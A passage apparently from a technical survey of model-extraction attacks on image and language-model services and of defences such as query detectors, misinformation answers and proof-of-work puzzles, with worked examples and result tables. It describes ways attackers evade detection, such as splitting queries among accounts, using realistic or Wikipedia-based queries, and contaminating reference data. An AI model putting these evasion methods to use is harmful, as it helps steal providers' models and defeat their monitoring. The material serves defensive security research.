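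FDINet can also look for accounts that work together. It first excludes clients that appear benign, then compares the average distortion indexes of the remaining clients in pairs. If two averages do not differ significantly, it classifies the clients as colluding. This method classified more than 91% of pairs correctly in a simulated service with 100 clients, 2 to 20 of them colluding. However, each client sent 50,000 queries, which is enough for a complete attack by some methods. Attackers who split their queries among accounts to avoid attention would leave much less data per account to compare.

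### SAME

*SAME* scores each query separately and needs neither outliers nor a record of a client's past queries. Its main part is a *masked autoencoder*, a network that learns to rebuild partly hidden training images. It rebuilds images like those in the training set well, so a large error in rebuilding a query suggests that the query is unusual.

JBDA images are only slightly altered versions of real ones, and the autoencoder rebuilds them about as well as benign images. The defender therefore trains a second classifier on rebuilt training images, so that its predictions match those the target makes on the originals. With $\hat x$ for the rebuilt query, $f$ for the target and $g$ for the second classifier, the score is

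$$S(x) = \alpha\,\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2 + (1-\alpha)\,\lVert f(x) - g(\hat x)\rVert^2 .$$

Suppose $\alpha = 0.5$ and the rebuilding error is 0.02 for both a user's photograph and a JBDA image. For the photograph, the target's two class probabilities are 0.90 and 0.10, and the second classifier gives 0.88 and 0.12. The squared differences add up to 0.0008, and the score is about 0.01. For the JBDA image, the target gives 0.60 and 0.40, but the second classifier gives 0.90 and 0.10. The squared differences add up to 0.18, and the score is 0.10.

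The next table shows the share of benign queries that SAME would flag if the defender set the threshold to catch 95% of attack queries. The attacks used 1,000 queries on MNIST and 6,000 on CIFAR-10. (The paper's text reports some better results on CIFAR-10 than its table of results, which is the source of these figures.)

| Target | JBDA | Surrogate images | DFME |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 27.4% | 1.3% | 0.0% |
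| CIFAR-10 | 56.7% | 44.0% | 12.5% |

On CIFAR-10, catching 95% of JBDA queries would mean flagging more than half of the benign ones. Even the DFME result would be hard to use where attacks are rare. If 100 of 10,000 queries came from DFME, SAME would flag 95 of those and about 1,240 benign queries. Rejecting every flagged query would drive customers away. The score is more useful for deciding which queries should get answers that are harder to obtain or less informative.

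The DFME test was also fairly easy, because after only 6,000 queries the generator's images probably still look much like noise.

### FlowGuard

*FlowGuard* (Schwarzer, Loevenich and colleagues, 2026) is designed to protect the intrusion-detection systems of energy networks, which classify traffic as normal or hostile. A thief could use a copy of such a system to design attacks that pass as normal traffic. These systems often return only hard labels, and an attacker may divide the queries among many accounts, so FlowGuard uses neither the target's answers nor the sender's identity. It estimates how probable each query is as legitimate data and blocks the improbable ones.

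It uses a network that gives a direction and speed for every point in the input space. A point that starts as random noise and follows these movements from time 0 to time 1 ends up as a realistic input. *Flow matching* trains this network by pairing a random noise point $x_0$ with a training example $x_1$, picking a point on the straight line between them, and having the network predict the movement $x_1 - x_0$ there.

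To judge a query $x$, FlowGuard runs the movement backwards to find the noise point $z_0$ where it would have started. The log-likelihood of the query is

$$\log p(x) = \log p_0(z_0) - \int_0^1 \mathrm{tr}\Big(\frac{\partial v}{\partial z}(z_t,t)\Big)\,dt ,$$

where $p_0$ is the density of the noise and $v$ is the movement. The integral measures how much the flow stretches the space around the point, since stretching spreads the same probability over a larger volume.

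Suppose each input is a single number, and the flow produces it by doubling a noise value. The integral is then $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. A query of 1 comes from a noise value of 0.5, where the standard normal log-density is −1.04. Subtracting the integral gives a log-likelihood of −1.74. A query of 6 comes from a noise value of 3, so its log-likelihood is −5.42 − 0.69 = −6.11. With a threshold of −4, FlowGuard would block the query of 6.

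FlowGuard was meant for network traffic, but Schwarzer's group tested it on a CIFAR-10 image classifier. For each attack they used 200 attack queries and 200 clean images, and they ran each condition once. In the distributed setting, 100 accounts shared the attack. Each cell gives the share of attack queries detected, then the share of clean queries flagged.

| Attack and setting | PRADA | FDINet | FlowGuard |
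|---|---|---|---|
| MAZE, one account | 84% / 0% | 55% / 53% | 97% / 17% |
| MAZE, 100 accounts | 0% / 0% | 50% / 53% | 97% / 17% |
| DisGUIDE, one account | 83% / 0% | 100% / 53% | 100% / 17% |
| DisGUIDE, 100 accounts | 0% / 0% | 100% / 53% | 100% / 17% |

FlowGuard ignores accounts, so its results did not change when the attacker used more of them. PRADA could not detect the attack in the distributed setting because each account sent only two queries.

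FlowGuard's false-positive rate of 17% would be too high for blocking individual queries, but the defender could count flags across the whole service. If 100 of 1,000 queries came from MAZE, FlowGuard would flag about 250 instead of the usual 170.

The poor figures for FDINet conflict with another retest. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Guardian*, ran it on CIFAR-10 in batches of 50, and it caught 89% of MAZE batches and 92% of DisGUIDE batches with false-positive rates below 2%. Part of the difference arises because these results come from a vote over each batch, while Schwarzer's group counted individual queries. If FDINet labels every DisGUIDE query and half of the clean ones malicious, a vote can still separate the two. But in the Schwarzer group's test it labelled 55% of MAZE queries and 53% of clean ones malicious, which is too small a gap for a vote over 50 queries to separate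 them reliably. The two groups must have used different MAZE images or a differently trained FDINet.

### Which queries stand out

The next table gives results for CIFAR-10 targets. Each cell shows the detection rate followed by the false-positive rate. The VarDetect figures come from the test by Sadeghzadeh's group. The rows aren't a ranking, because judging one query is harder than judging 500 together.

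| Detector | Queries per decision | JBDA | Generator trained from scratch | Real surrogate images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VarDetect | 100 | 100% / 0.15% | not tested | 0.7% / 0.15% |
| VarDetect | 500 | 100% / 0.13% | not tested | 74% / 0.13% |
| FDINet | 50 | 90% / 4.1% | 100% / 1.7% (DFME) | 80% / 4.1% |
| SAME | 1 | 95% / 57% | 95% / 13% (DFME) | 95% / 44% |
| FlowGuard | 1 | not tested | 97% / 17% (MAZE) | not tested |

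FDINet and SAME detect generator images most easily, because each image is unusual by itself. PRADA easily detected JBDA queries but mostly missed DFME's generated images in Yao's comparison, which suggests that a defender could benefit from combining PRADA with one of the other two.

JBDA images are hard to recognize individually because each is close to a real photograph. Yet VarDetect caught every JBDA attacker after 100 queries. One likely reason is that MMD compares whole batches, and a batch made from a few seeds is much less varied than ordinary traffic.

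Surrogate images are harder to detect when they closely resemble the training data. Yao's group attribute FDINet's lower detection rate on CIFAR-10 to the surrogate dataset, CINIC-10, which partly overlaps with CIFAR-10.

FlowGuard could let some real images through because it blocks only queries with low likelihood. Models that estimate likelihood sometimes give unrelated images a higher likelihood than the data they learned from. For example, a model trained on CIFAR-10 can rate photographs of house numbers as more likely than CIFAR-10 images. Schwarzer's group acknowledge the problem with likelihoods and limit their claims to data-free attacks.

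### Learning the chosen outliers

VarDetect and FDINet learn from examples of abnormal inputs, and such a detector may learn to recognize those examples instead of attacks in general. Yang's group demonstrated this problem by training a detector on real images and on fakes from DFME, another GAN and an image generator of the same family as Stable Diffusion. The detector recognized 97% of DFME images but only 79% of MAZE images, 65% of DaST images and 57% of images from QUDA, an attack that uses a pretrained GAN. On average, it caught 73% of the images from seven attacks and flagged 8% of real ones.

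Pal's group reply that their outliers do not imitate any particular attack. They deliberately blended training images with noise instead of perturbing them as JBDA does, and the encoder still placed all three kinds of attack image nearer to the outliers than to the training data. This is a fair answer for JBDA, but the choice of outliers may still matter. VarDetect detected noise most easily and photographs least easily, which is also the order in which they resemble noisy training images.

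Yao's group answer that the auxiliary images did not overlap with the attackers' surrogate images. But for three of the four tasks, both sets came from the same dataset, so FDINet's results against surrogate images on those tasks are probably too favourable. On the faces task the two datasets were different, and FDINet still caught 84% of short batches and 93% of long ones. Its success against DFME and DaST is better evidence that it generalizes, because its training data included no generator images.

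SAME and FlowGuard avoid the objection by learning only from legitimate data. *SAME* compares its method with outlier exposure, which trains the target model to give low-confidence predictions on a chosen set of outliers. With Tiny ImageNet as the outliers and a threshold that catches 95% of DFME queries, outlier exposure flagged 44% of benign CIFAR-10 queries and SAME flagged 12.5%. On MNIST, both methods caught DFME with almost no false alarms, so the choice of outliers seems to matter less when the attack images are very unlike the legitimate data.

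Yang's group kept the outliers but trained the detector on gradients instead of images. To get the gradients, they passed each image through a network that an earlier project had trained to tell real photographs of bedrooms from generated ones, and calculated how strongly each pixel affected the network's output. The gradients lose much of the picture's content but keep traces of how a generator builds images. This change raised average detection over the seven attacks from 73% to 95% and lowered the false-positive rate from 8% to 4%. Detection of QUDA improved the most, from 57% to 92%.

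The same traces appear in realistic generated pictures. In batches of 50, Yang's detector caught 94% of those made with Stable Diffusion, FDINet caught 80% and SEAT caught 6%. Attackers who download a pretrained generator can therefore still be detected, even when each picture looks ordinary to a person. But the traces show only that a picture is artificial, and AI-generated pictures that a customer sends for an honest purpose would contain them too.

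## Answering suspicious queries differently

A detector like FlowGuard, which flagged 17% of ordinary images, raises too many false alarms for a provider to close an account after each one. The provider can instead keep answering, but make the answers to suspicious queries less useful for training a copy or harder to obtain.

### Mixing in a wrong answer

*Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation*, by Kariyappa and Qureshi, proposed an early defence of this kind. It runs a second network, called the misinformation network, next to the target model. This network learns from the target's training data to give the correct class a low probability, by minimizing $-\ln(1 - h_y(x))$, where $h_y(x)$ is its probability for the true class $y$.

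The outlier score is the target's own highest class probability, $y_{\max}$. A low value suggests an unusual input, and training the target with outlier exposure strengthens the signal. With $f$ for the target, the client receives

$$y' = (1-\alpha)\,f(x) + \alpha\,h(x), \qquad \alpha = \frac{1}{1+e^{\nu(y_{\max}-\tau)}} .$$

The threshold $\tau$ sets how much confidence a query needs to get a true answer, and $\nu$ sets how sharply the answer changes around that threshold.

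Suppose $\tau = 0.7$, and for one image the target gives probabilities of 0.701 for "cat", 0.200 for "dog" and 0.099 for "deer", while the misinformation network gives 0.05, 0.15 and 0.80. Kariyappa and Qureshi use $\nu = 1000$, so $\alpha = 1/(1+e) \approx 0.27$, and the client receives 0.53 for "cat" and 0.29 for "deer". If the target instead gave 0.699 for "cat" and 0.101 for "deer", $\alpha$ would be 0.73, and the client would receive 0.22 for "cat" and 0.61 for "deer". The answer is almost entirely false at a confidence of 0.69 and almost entirely true at 0.71, so the defence practically switches between the two networks' answers at $\tau$, even though the formula is gradual.

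Raising $\tau$ gives false answers to more attack queries, but also to more queries from honest users. (The paper says at one point that lowering $\tau$ has this effect, which contradicts its own formula.) In the original tests, the defence cut the copies' accuracy by up to 40% while reducing accuracy for honest users by less than 0.5%. With stronger protection on a dataset of 17 kinds of flower, the copy reached only 14.3% accuracy, but accuracy for honest users fell from 98.2% to 91.1%. At the same accuracy for honest users, Prediction Poisoning, an earlier defence that distorts every answer, left the copy at 63.6%.

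In *ModelGuard*, Tang, Dai and colleagues (2024) tested Adaptive Misinformation on other targets and found that it gave less protection in some cases. Their Jacobian queries started from 1,000 real images.

| Target | Attack queries | Copy's accuracy without and with the defence | Honest accuracy without and with the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Surrogate photographs | 87.3% → 82.8% | 93.7% → 92.4% |
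| CIFAR-10 | Jacobian steps | 75.5% → 59.6% | 93.7% → 92.4% |
| 200 bird species | Surrogate photographs | 71.3% → 52.1% | 82.2% → 81.2% |
| 200 bird species | Jacobian steps | 28.5% → 5.3% | 82.2% → 81.2% |

Ullah and Khojasteh (2026), in *ADS-C*, suggest comparing the accuracy the copy loses with the accuracy honest users lose. If the two losses are equal, the provider might as well serve a worse model. When the attacker queried with surrogate photographs, Adaptive Misinformation lowered the bird copy's accuracy by about 20 points for each point honest users lost, but the CIFAR-10 copy's by only 3.5.

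The choice of outliers may explain the weak CIFAR-10 result. Tang's group used images of house numbers as the outliers for that target, while the attacker sent photographs of everyday things. Kariyappa and Qureshi had used outliers that were much more like the attacker's queries, with ImageNet photographs as the outliers and CIFAR-100 photographs as the queries.

An attacker who knows the defence and corrects for it can do even better. In the strongest such test by Tang's group, the CIFAR-10 copy recovered to 87.1%, almost the same as without the defence. This is close to a worst case, because the simulated attacker searched only near the true answers, and a real attacker wouldn't know where those were.

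### Random answers for generated images

*MisGUIDE* (Gurve, Behera and colleagues, 2024) is a similar defence designed specifically against data-free attacks. It gives a flagged query a random answer only with probability $p$, and otherwise the true one, to reduce the harm to honest users whose queries the detector wrongly flags.

Their detector is a vision transformer, a large image network that they took ready-trained and then trained further on the target's data. It turns each image into a list of numbers, $z$. For each class $c$, the defender computes the mean $\mu_c$ and the covariance matrix $\Sigma_c$ of these lists over the training images. The score of a query is its squared *Mahalanobis distance* to the nearest class,

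$$\min_c\,(z-\mu_c)^{\top}\Sigma_c^{-1}(z-\mu_c),$$

which counts a deviation as large if the class's own images rarely vary in that direction. The next table gives results on CIFAR-10 with $p = 0.7$.

| | No defence | Adaptive Misinformation | MisGUIDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy made by DFME | 88.4% | 14.0% | 22.5% |
| Copy made by DisGUIDE, soft labels | 94.2% | 13.4% | 24.3% |
| Copy made by DisGUIDE, hard labels | 87.5% | 22.6% | 27.3% |
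| Honest accuracy | 95.5% | 77.2% | 91.8% |

Both defences ruined the copies. Adaptive Misinformation damaged them more, but it lowered accuracy for honest users by 18.3 points, against 3.7 for MisGUIDE. Gurve's group did not compare the defences at equal accuracy for honest users, so we can't tell from these results which is better. Adaptive Misinformation reduced that accuracy far less in the other two papers, so a lower threshold would presumably have spared many honest users here too.

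The loss of 3.7 points suggests that MisGUIDE flagged roughly 6% of honest queries. This estimate assumes that the target would have classified 95.5% of the flagged queries correctly and that a random answer is right 10% of the time, so each flagged query results in $0.7 \times 0.855 \approx 0.6$ fewer correct answers on average.

A copy fails even when 30% of the answers to flagged queries are true. DFME estimates slopes from pairs of nearly identical images, and both answers in a flagged pair are true only $0.3^2 = 9\%$ of the time. But DisGUIDE sends no such pairs, and its copies did almost as badly, so the random answers in the substitute's own training data must cause much of the failure.

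A practical objection is that a provider would probably want to sell access to the detector instead of the target model it protects. The detector classifies CIFAR-10 images more accurately than the target, with at least 98% accuracy.

### Making clients compute

In *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work*, Dziedzic and colleagues describe a defense that leaves every answer correct but requires the client to solve a puzzle before reading it. The puzzle gets harder as the client's queries reveal more about the model.

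The puzzle is a version of HashCash, which also underlies Bitcoin mining. The server sends a string of characters, and the client must find an ending to add to it. A *hash function*, which scrambles any text into a fixed-length number, must turn the combined string into a number that begins with $k$ zeros in binary. Trial and error is the only practical way to find such an ending, and it takes $2^k$ attempts on average, so each extra zero doubles the work. The server can check the solution by computing the hash once.

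To judge how much a query reveals, the provider trains 50 to 250 "teacher" models on its own data and lets them vote on the query's class. A query on which they agree costs little. The calculation, borrowed from research on privacy, adds random noise to the votes and bounds the chance that the noise changes the winner:

$$\frac12\sum_{i\ne i^*}\operatorname{erfc}\!\Big(\frac{n_{i^*}-n_i}{2\sigma}\Big),$$

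where $n_i$ is the number of votes for class $i$, $i^*$ is the winning class, $\sigma$ is the size of the noise, and erfc is a function that falls quickly from 1 towards 0. With 50 teachers and $\sigma = 2$, a vote of 48 to 2 gives a chance of practically zero, and a vote of 26 to 24 gives 24%.

The server adds up each client's costs and compares the total with that expected of an ordinary user after the same number of queries. The computing time it requires of the client grows exponentially with the difference. The table shows the measured times for a CIFAR-10 target. The last column gives the accuracy of a copy trained on the answers each client received, including the honest user.

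| Who sends the queries | Queries | Time without puzzles | Time with puzzles | Copy's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest user | 9,000 | 148 seconds | 182 seconds | 65.7% |
| Attacker with real images of the right kind, half of them unlabelled | 8,000 | 132 seconds | 163 seconds | 91.7% |
| JBDA | 9,000 | 148 seconds | 200 seconds | 30.5% |
| *Knockoff Nets* with CIFAR-100 photographs | 9,000 | 148 seconds | 6.6 hours | 64.0% |
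| DFME | 20 million | 3.7 days | 34 days | 87.2% |

The honest user waited 23% longer, and the attacker with CIFAR-100 photographs waited about 160 times longer. DFME took only nine times longer, and about 5 and 19 times longer on SVHN and MNIST. JBDA was barely slower than honest use on CIFAR-10, because its images stay close to real ones and the teachers mostly agree on them.

These results depend heavily on how the provider measures what a query reveals. Dziedzic's group also tested a measure that replaces the teachers' votes with the labels of the most similar training images. With this measure, DFME would have needed more than 7,000 years on CIFAR-10, and a JBDA attack with 10,000 queries took 30 times longer than without puzzles. Honest users waited only about 22% longer.

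The main version keeps a running total for each account, so attackers can avoid the steepest charges by splitting their queries among several accounts, as Tang's group points out. Dziedzic's group suggests charging for each query separately but leaves testing this to future work.

### When attack queries are ordinary

All three defences depend on attack queries being unlike honest ones. *MISLEADER* (2025) criticizes this assumption, arguing that modern models learn from such diverse data that few inputs are clearly out-of-distribution. The proof-of-work results support the criticism. An attacker with real images of the right kind got the best copy in the table, and the defence increased their time by no greater a factor than it did for an honest user.

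Researchers still rely on the assumption that attack queries look unusual. *Defending against Model Extraction for GNNs with Model Reprogramming* (2026), which protects models that classify networks of linked data, uses a set of outliers to calibrate its defence. *QUEEN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) starts from nearly the opposite idea. In a preliminary experiment, images near the centre of their class, as measured in the target's features, trained a better classifier than images near the edge. QUEEN therefore treats the most typical queries as the most revealing, and distorts the answers more aggressively once a user's queries cover enough of a class. This means ordinary images can trigger the defence, even when a legitimate customer sends them in large numbers.

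*MISLEADER* does without any judgement about individual queries. The provider replaces the original model with one trained for two goals at once:

- The served model should give the same answers as the original on ordinary inputs.
- A simulated copy, trained on the served model's answers, should perform badly.

The two goals form a nested problem, because the provider has to know how well a copy would learn from each version of the served model. The provider doesn't know what the attacker's queries will be, so it uses altered training images in their place. It trains several models of different designs this way and returns their combined answer, so the protection depends less on one guess about the attacker's network.

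On CIFAR-10, this reduced the accuracy of a DFME copy from 87.4% to 40.7%, while the served model's accuracy rose slightly, from 94.9% to 95.5%. Across several substitute designs, the copy lost 35 to 47 points. The copy from a data-free attack using only hard labels lost much less, falling from 84.7% to 71.0%. The provider can change many of the probabilities in a soft label without affecting the top class, but it can change a hard label only by returning a different class.

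MisGUIDE left a worse DFME copy, with 22.5% accuracy, but also gave honest users less accurate answers. The figures come from different experiments, and *MISLEADER* does not compare its method with MisGUIDE or Adaptive Misinformation. Its data-free results also come from generated images, which are usually easy to recognize as outliers, so they are weak evidence of how well the method works against an attacker with realistic queries.

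Ullah and Khojasteh tested an attacker whose images came from the same distribution as the target's training data. They adapted antidistillation sampling, a defence for language models that shifts probability towards answers that would make a student model worse. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) include it in their benchmark in *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*. Applied directly to a CIFAR-10 classifier, it lowered accuracy by 32.9 points for honest users and 29.6 points for the copy, so it hurt honest users more. Their version, ADS-C, limits the change for each input so that the top class always stays the same. The copy still lost 29.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 17.4 on CIFAR-100, while honest users who read only the top class lost nothing.

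ADS-C offers no protection against an attacker who uses only the top-class labels. On CIFAR-10, the copy trained on altered probabilities was 29.7 points worse than one trained on these labels alone, so a sensible attacker would ignore the probabilities. The defence removes the advantage of seeing probabilities, but that advantage can be small, since DisGUIDE also makes good CIFAR-10 copies from top-class labels.

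### Honest users with unusual inputs

The accuracies for honest users in these papers are averages over test images that resemble the training data, so they don't show how unevenly a defence can affect users. Suppose a clinic sends 1% of the queries to a skin-cancer classifier, and its camera produces colours that were rare in the training photographs. Without a defence, the classifier is right about 90% of the clinic's pictures. If Adaptive Misinformation reduces this to 40%, the accuracy of the whole service falls by only half a point, even though most of the clinic's answers are now wrong.

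The clinic might not notice that it is getting false answers. An undefended model often shows low confidence on unfamiliar pictures, so a doctor knows to look again. Kariyappa and Qureshi propose adjusting the confidence of true and false answers until they look alike, so that an attacker can't tell which to discard. The adjustment would also hide this warning sign from the doctor. MisGUIDE would give the clinic's flagged pictures a true answer 30% of the time, but the doctor couldn't tell which answers were true.

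Proof of work is safer for such users because the answers stay correct and the delay is visible. A customer with an honest reason to send 9,000 CIFAR-100 photographs to the CIFAR-10 model would still wait the same 6.6 hours as the attacker, but could ask the provider for an exemption.

ADS-C never changes the top class, even for a very unusual picture, but users who need the probabilities would still receive distorted ones. A doctor deciding whether to order a biopsy, for example, may care whether the second most likely class is melanoma. The risk with MISLEADER is harder to judge. Its training preserves the original model's answers on ordinary inputs and makes copying difficult on altered ones, so the answers may have changed most on unusual pictures, and an average over ordinary test images wouldn't show that change.

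## Text queries against language models

Most of the attacks so far send images, and an algorithm can change a pixel by however small an amount is needed. Language services accept only text. An attacker without suitable text has to invent queries, but they don't have to make sense.

### Copying BERT with random words

BERT is a language model that Google trained on a large amount of ordinary text and released in 2018. Anyone can download its weights and *fine-tune* them, or train them a little further for one task. Krishna, Tomar and colleagues (2019), in *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs*, copied four fine-tuned models. Their attacker had no examples from the task but also started from BERT's public weights.

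"Thieves on Sesame Street" compared random strings of words from a Wikipedia vocabulary with queries built from real Wikipedia sentences and paragraphs. For tasks with two-part inputs, the attacker needed simple rules to link the parts. For question answering, the attacker made each question from random words in the passage, with a word such as "what" at the front and a question mark at the end, so the questions were nonsense even when the passage was real.

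| Task | Queries | Estimated cost | Target's score | Copy from random words | Copy from Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2: is a film review positive? | 67,349 | $62 | 93.1% | 90.1% | 91.4% |
| MNLI: does one sentence follow from another? | 392,702 | $388 | 85.8% | 76.3% | 77.8% |
| SQuAD: find the answer in a passage | 87,599 | $115 | 90.6 | 79.1 | 86.1 |
| BoolQ: answer yes or no about a passage | 9,427 | $5 | 76.1% | failed | 66.8% |

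(The SQuAD figures are F1 scores, which measure how much the words of an answer overlap with those of the correct one.)

On three tasks, copies made with random words scored 3 to 12 points below the target. Copies made with Wikipedia text did better, especially on SQuAD. On BoolQ, random words failed, and the copy made with Wikipedia text did little better than always giving the more common answer, which scores 62.1%. Using fifty times as many queries raised the copy's score to 72.7%, at an estimated cost of $516.

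Real text helped most when there were few queries. With about 6,700 queries, the film-review copy reached 89.6% using Wikipedia text and 75.9% using random words. Using ten times as many random queries raised the SQuAD copy's score to 85.8, almost the same as its score with Wikipedia text at the original budget. Using hard labels instead of soft ones lowered scores by less than one point on all three classification tasks.

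### Why nonsense was enough

The public weights explain much of this success. BERT already represents English well, so the copy mainly has to learn the task from the queries. Krishna's group repeated the SQuAD attack with QANet, a network without pretraining. QANet scored 79.5 when trained on real questions with the target's answers, but only 55.9 when trained on random words, a drop of almost 24 points. The BERT copy trained on random words scored less than 12 points below the target.

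The target's answers to nonsense were often arbitrary. The researchers trained five SQuAD models that differed only in their random starting point. The models' answers had an average overlap of 90.4 on real test questions but only 41.2 on random queries. Copies trained on nonsense queries that the five models answered similarly outperformed copies trained on the same amount of other nonsense.

This is consistent with DisGUIDE, which looks for images on which two substitutes disagree. Disagreement between substitutes shows that the copy still has something to learn, but disagreement between independently trained targets suggests that the answer is partly an accident of training. A useful query has an answer that the copy has not yet learned and that does not depend on such accidents.

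The nonsense questions that were useful for extraction didn't make much sense to people either. Three volunteers answered random questions on which all five models agreed, and matched the models' exact answer only 22% of the time. They answered 77% of ordinary SQuAD questions correctly.

### Recognizing the nonsense

An ordinary user would rarely send such text, so Krishna and colleagues trained a classifier to recognize it from the target model's internal features and output scores. They trained it on real task examples and attack queries made with Wikipedia text.

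| Test set | MNLI | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|
| New attack queries made with Wikipedia text | 99.3% | 98.8% |
| Attack queries made of random words | 99.1% | 99.9% |
| Real examples with their words shuffled | 87.4% | 99.7% |

These are accuracies, so they don't show how many honest users the classifier would flag. The researchers suggest giving random answers to flagged queries, so the attacker would learn nothing from them.

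They also point out that the classifier was trained on only one kind of nonsense, so an attacker could look for another kind that it accepts. The classifier could also wrongly flag real questions from an unfamiliar subject. An attacker who can collect genuine questions doesn't need nonsense, so the defence is useful only for tasks where such questions are hard to get.

A model can also reject nonsense queries itself. The group tested a target trained on a later version of SQuAD, in which a third of the questions have no answer in the passage. The target returned "no answer" for 97.2% of random queries and 78.6% of those based on Wikipedia. The copies trained on these queries scored 48.8 and 64.3 respectively, while the target scored 80.4. Rejecting queries slows an attacker, but the attacker can see which ones failed and leave them out of training.

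### Why small steps fail on words

JBDA relies on moving an input by a small, fixed amount. A language model represents each word as a list of numbers, called an *embedding*, and an attacker can use the substitute to calculate a gradient for those numbers. But the service accepts only words, and most points in the embedding space don't correspond to any word.

Suppose each word's embedding has two numbers, with "good" at (1.0, 0.2) and "fine" at (0.7, 0.3), and the signs of the gradient are (−1, +1). A step of 0.1 moves "good" to (0.9, 0.3), where the nearest word is still "good", so the attacker sends the same query again. A step of 0.2 moves it to (0.8, 0.4), where the nearest word is "fine". Replacing "good" with "fine" changes the embedding by (−0.3, +0.1) instead of the intended (−0.2, +0.2). With a whole vocabulary and hundreds of dimensions, the attacker either changes nothing or makes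 a jump whose effect the gradient approximates poorly.

Krishna's group tried to find informative queries with HotFlip, a method that uses gradients to choose which part of a text to replace, but had limited success.

Generators designed for images have a similar problem with text. DFME shifts an image by 0.001 and measures how the target's answer changes, but a sentence can't be changed by so small an amount. DisGUIDE doesn't need this measurement, but it still has to compute how a small change in the generator's weights would affect the substitutes' answers. If the generator picks words, a small change in its weights usually leaves every word the same, so the gradient is zero. Occasionally the change swaps a word, and the answers jump. The GAN that Shi's group trained on tweets avoided this problem by producing word counts, which didn't have to be turned into readable text.

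Text queries therefore lack JBDA's fixed distances and DFME's near-identical pairs. A defender can still look for strange text, repeated wording and an unusual mix of topics.

### Comparing windows of 1,500 queries

In *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, Liu, Guo and Dong look for an unusual mix of queries. A *sentence encoder* first converts each query to an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The detector then uses maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) to compare the embeddings from a window of 1,500 queries with those from past benign traffic.

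The defender sets the threshold using only benign traffic, by comparing 1,000 pairs of benign batches and taking the score that 95% of the pairs stay below. The detector then compares each new window with 20 benign batches and flags the window if the average score exceeds the threshold.

Liu's group tested the method on fourteen pairs of attack queries and normal queries. Eight pairs used the random and Wikipedia-based queries from the BERT attacks. The other six used medical questions, SQuAD questions inside a fixed template, and Wikipedia text selected by an attack called MeaeQ. The next table shows the percentage of windows that each detector flagged, averaged over the fourteen pairs.

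| Detector | No attack queries | 5% attack queries | 10% | 25% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0.3 | 59.0 | 93.7 | 100 | 100 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 14.2 | 70.5 | 83.2 | 91.9 | 100 |
| SEAT, adapted | 13.6 | 31.7 | 64.5 | 93.2 | 100 |
| PRADA, adapted | 7.3 | 18.9 | 25.4 | 58.2 | 77.8 |

MMD detected every window that contained only attack queries and almost never flagged a benign one. When attack queries made up 5% of a window (75 of 1,500), MMD missed about two in five such windows. Mahalanobis distance, measured from the centre of benign traffic, caught more of them but also flagged one benign window in seven.

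A threshold at the 95th percentile would normally give a false-positive rate of about 5%, but the observed rate was 0.3%. The likely reason is that the threshold comes from single comparisons, while each new window's score is an average of 20 comparisons, which varies less. When the researchers used one comparison per window, the false-positive rate was 5.3%.

The false-positive rate may also be based on less data than it seems. The benign test windows came from a fifth of each normal dataset. If the BoolQ test used the 9,427 questions in the training set, this fifth had fewer than 1,900 questions, so windows of 1,500 would have shared most of their questions.

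PRADA and SEAT were designed for images, but the versions in the table measure distances between sentence embeddings. They also flag windows that are unusual in either direction, for instance with queries that are too similar or too different. Without these changes, PRADA flagged 51.6% of benign query streams and 49.0% of attack streams, no better than chance. SEAT flagged 14.3% of benign accounts and 15.0% of attackers.

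MMD also needs large windows. In a test on five of the pairs, it caught 74.4% of windows in which 5% of the queries were attack queries when each window had 1,500 queries, but only 1.2% when each had 100.

### The hardest queries to detect

Detection rates differ widely between sources of attack queries, which the averages don't show. The table gives MMD's detection rates for the BERT attacks when attack queries made up 5% and 10% of the window.

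| Task | Random words | Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 88.0% / 100% | 52.7% / 100% |
| MNLI | 65.3% / 100% | 11.3% / 100% |
| SQuAD | 86.0% / 100% | 4.0% / 60.7% |
| BoolQ | 90.7% / 100% | 4.0% / 51.3% |

Wikipedia-based queries were hardest to detect on SQuAD and BoolQ. Both datasets take their passages from Wikipedia, so honest and attack queries cover similar subjects in a similar style. These two pairs account for nearly all the misses at 10%.

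In the opposite case, the attacker sent SQuAD questions, the same kind that honest users sent, but put the same instructions around each one. MMD caught every window, even at 5%, because of the repeated wording.

In the BERT attacks, the queries that were harder to detect also produced better copies. On SQuAD, a copy made with Wikipedia text scored 86.1, while one made with random words scored 79.1. Real surrogate images gave attackers the same advantage.

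The detector may have done poorly on SQuAD partly because its sentence encoder captures the general meaning of a query, which may hardly change when only the question is scrambled. The classifier by Krishna's group could recognize individual queries of the same kind, but it had access to the target's internal features and had trained on examples of the attack.

Attackers can choose queries that look more like benign traffic, but the copied model is then less accurate. When Liu's group tried this with MeaeQ on film reviews, the detection rate for windows with 5% attack queries fell from 84% to 70%, and the copy's accuracy fell from 76.4% to 67.4%. Every window with at least 10% attack queries was still detected. The group tested only one attack on one task, and they expect that stronger attempts are possible.

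Attack queries in the supposedly benign reference data harm detection more. When they made up 5% of the reference data, MMD flagged 62.7% of clean windows but only 0.3% of windows that also contained 5% attack queries, because the detector had learned to treat that share as normal. A provider that calibrates its detector during an unnoticed campaign could contaminate its reference data in this way.

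The benign traffic in these tests was also much narrower than a general chatbot's, because most of the pairs drew it from one dataset, such as film reviews or news. A chatbot receives questions on all these subjects, so Wikipedia text would probably stand out less.

### Campaigns against commercial chatbots

AI companies usually use the term *distillation* for copying a language model through its written answers. The aim is generally to improve another model's coding or reasoning, not to match the target's answer on every input.

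In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of distillation attacks on its model Claude. It counted over 16 million exchanges from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and attributed more than 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax. One sample prompt, an instruction to act as an expert data analyst and support its insights with complete reasoning, could easily come from an honest customer.

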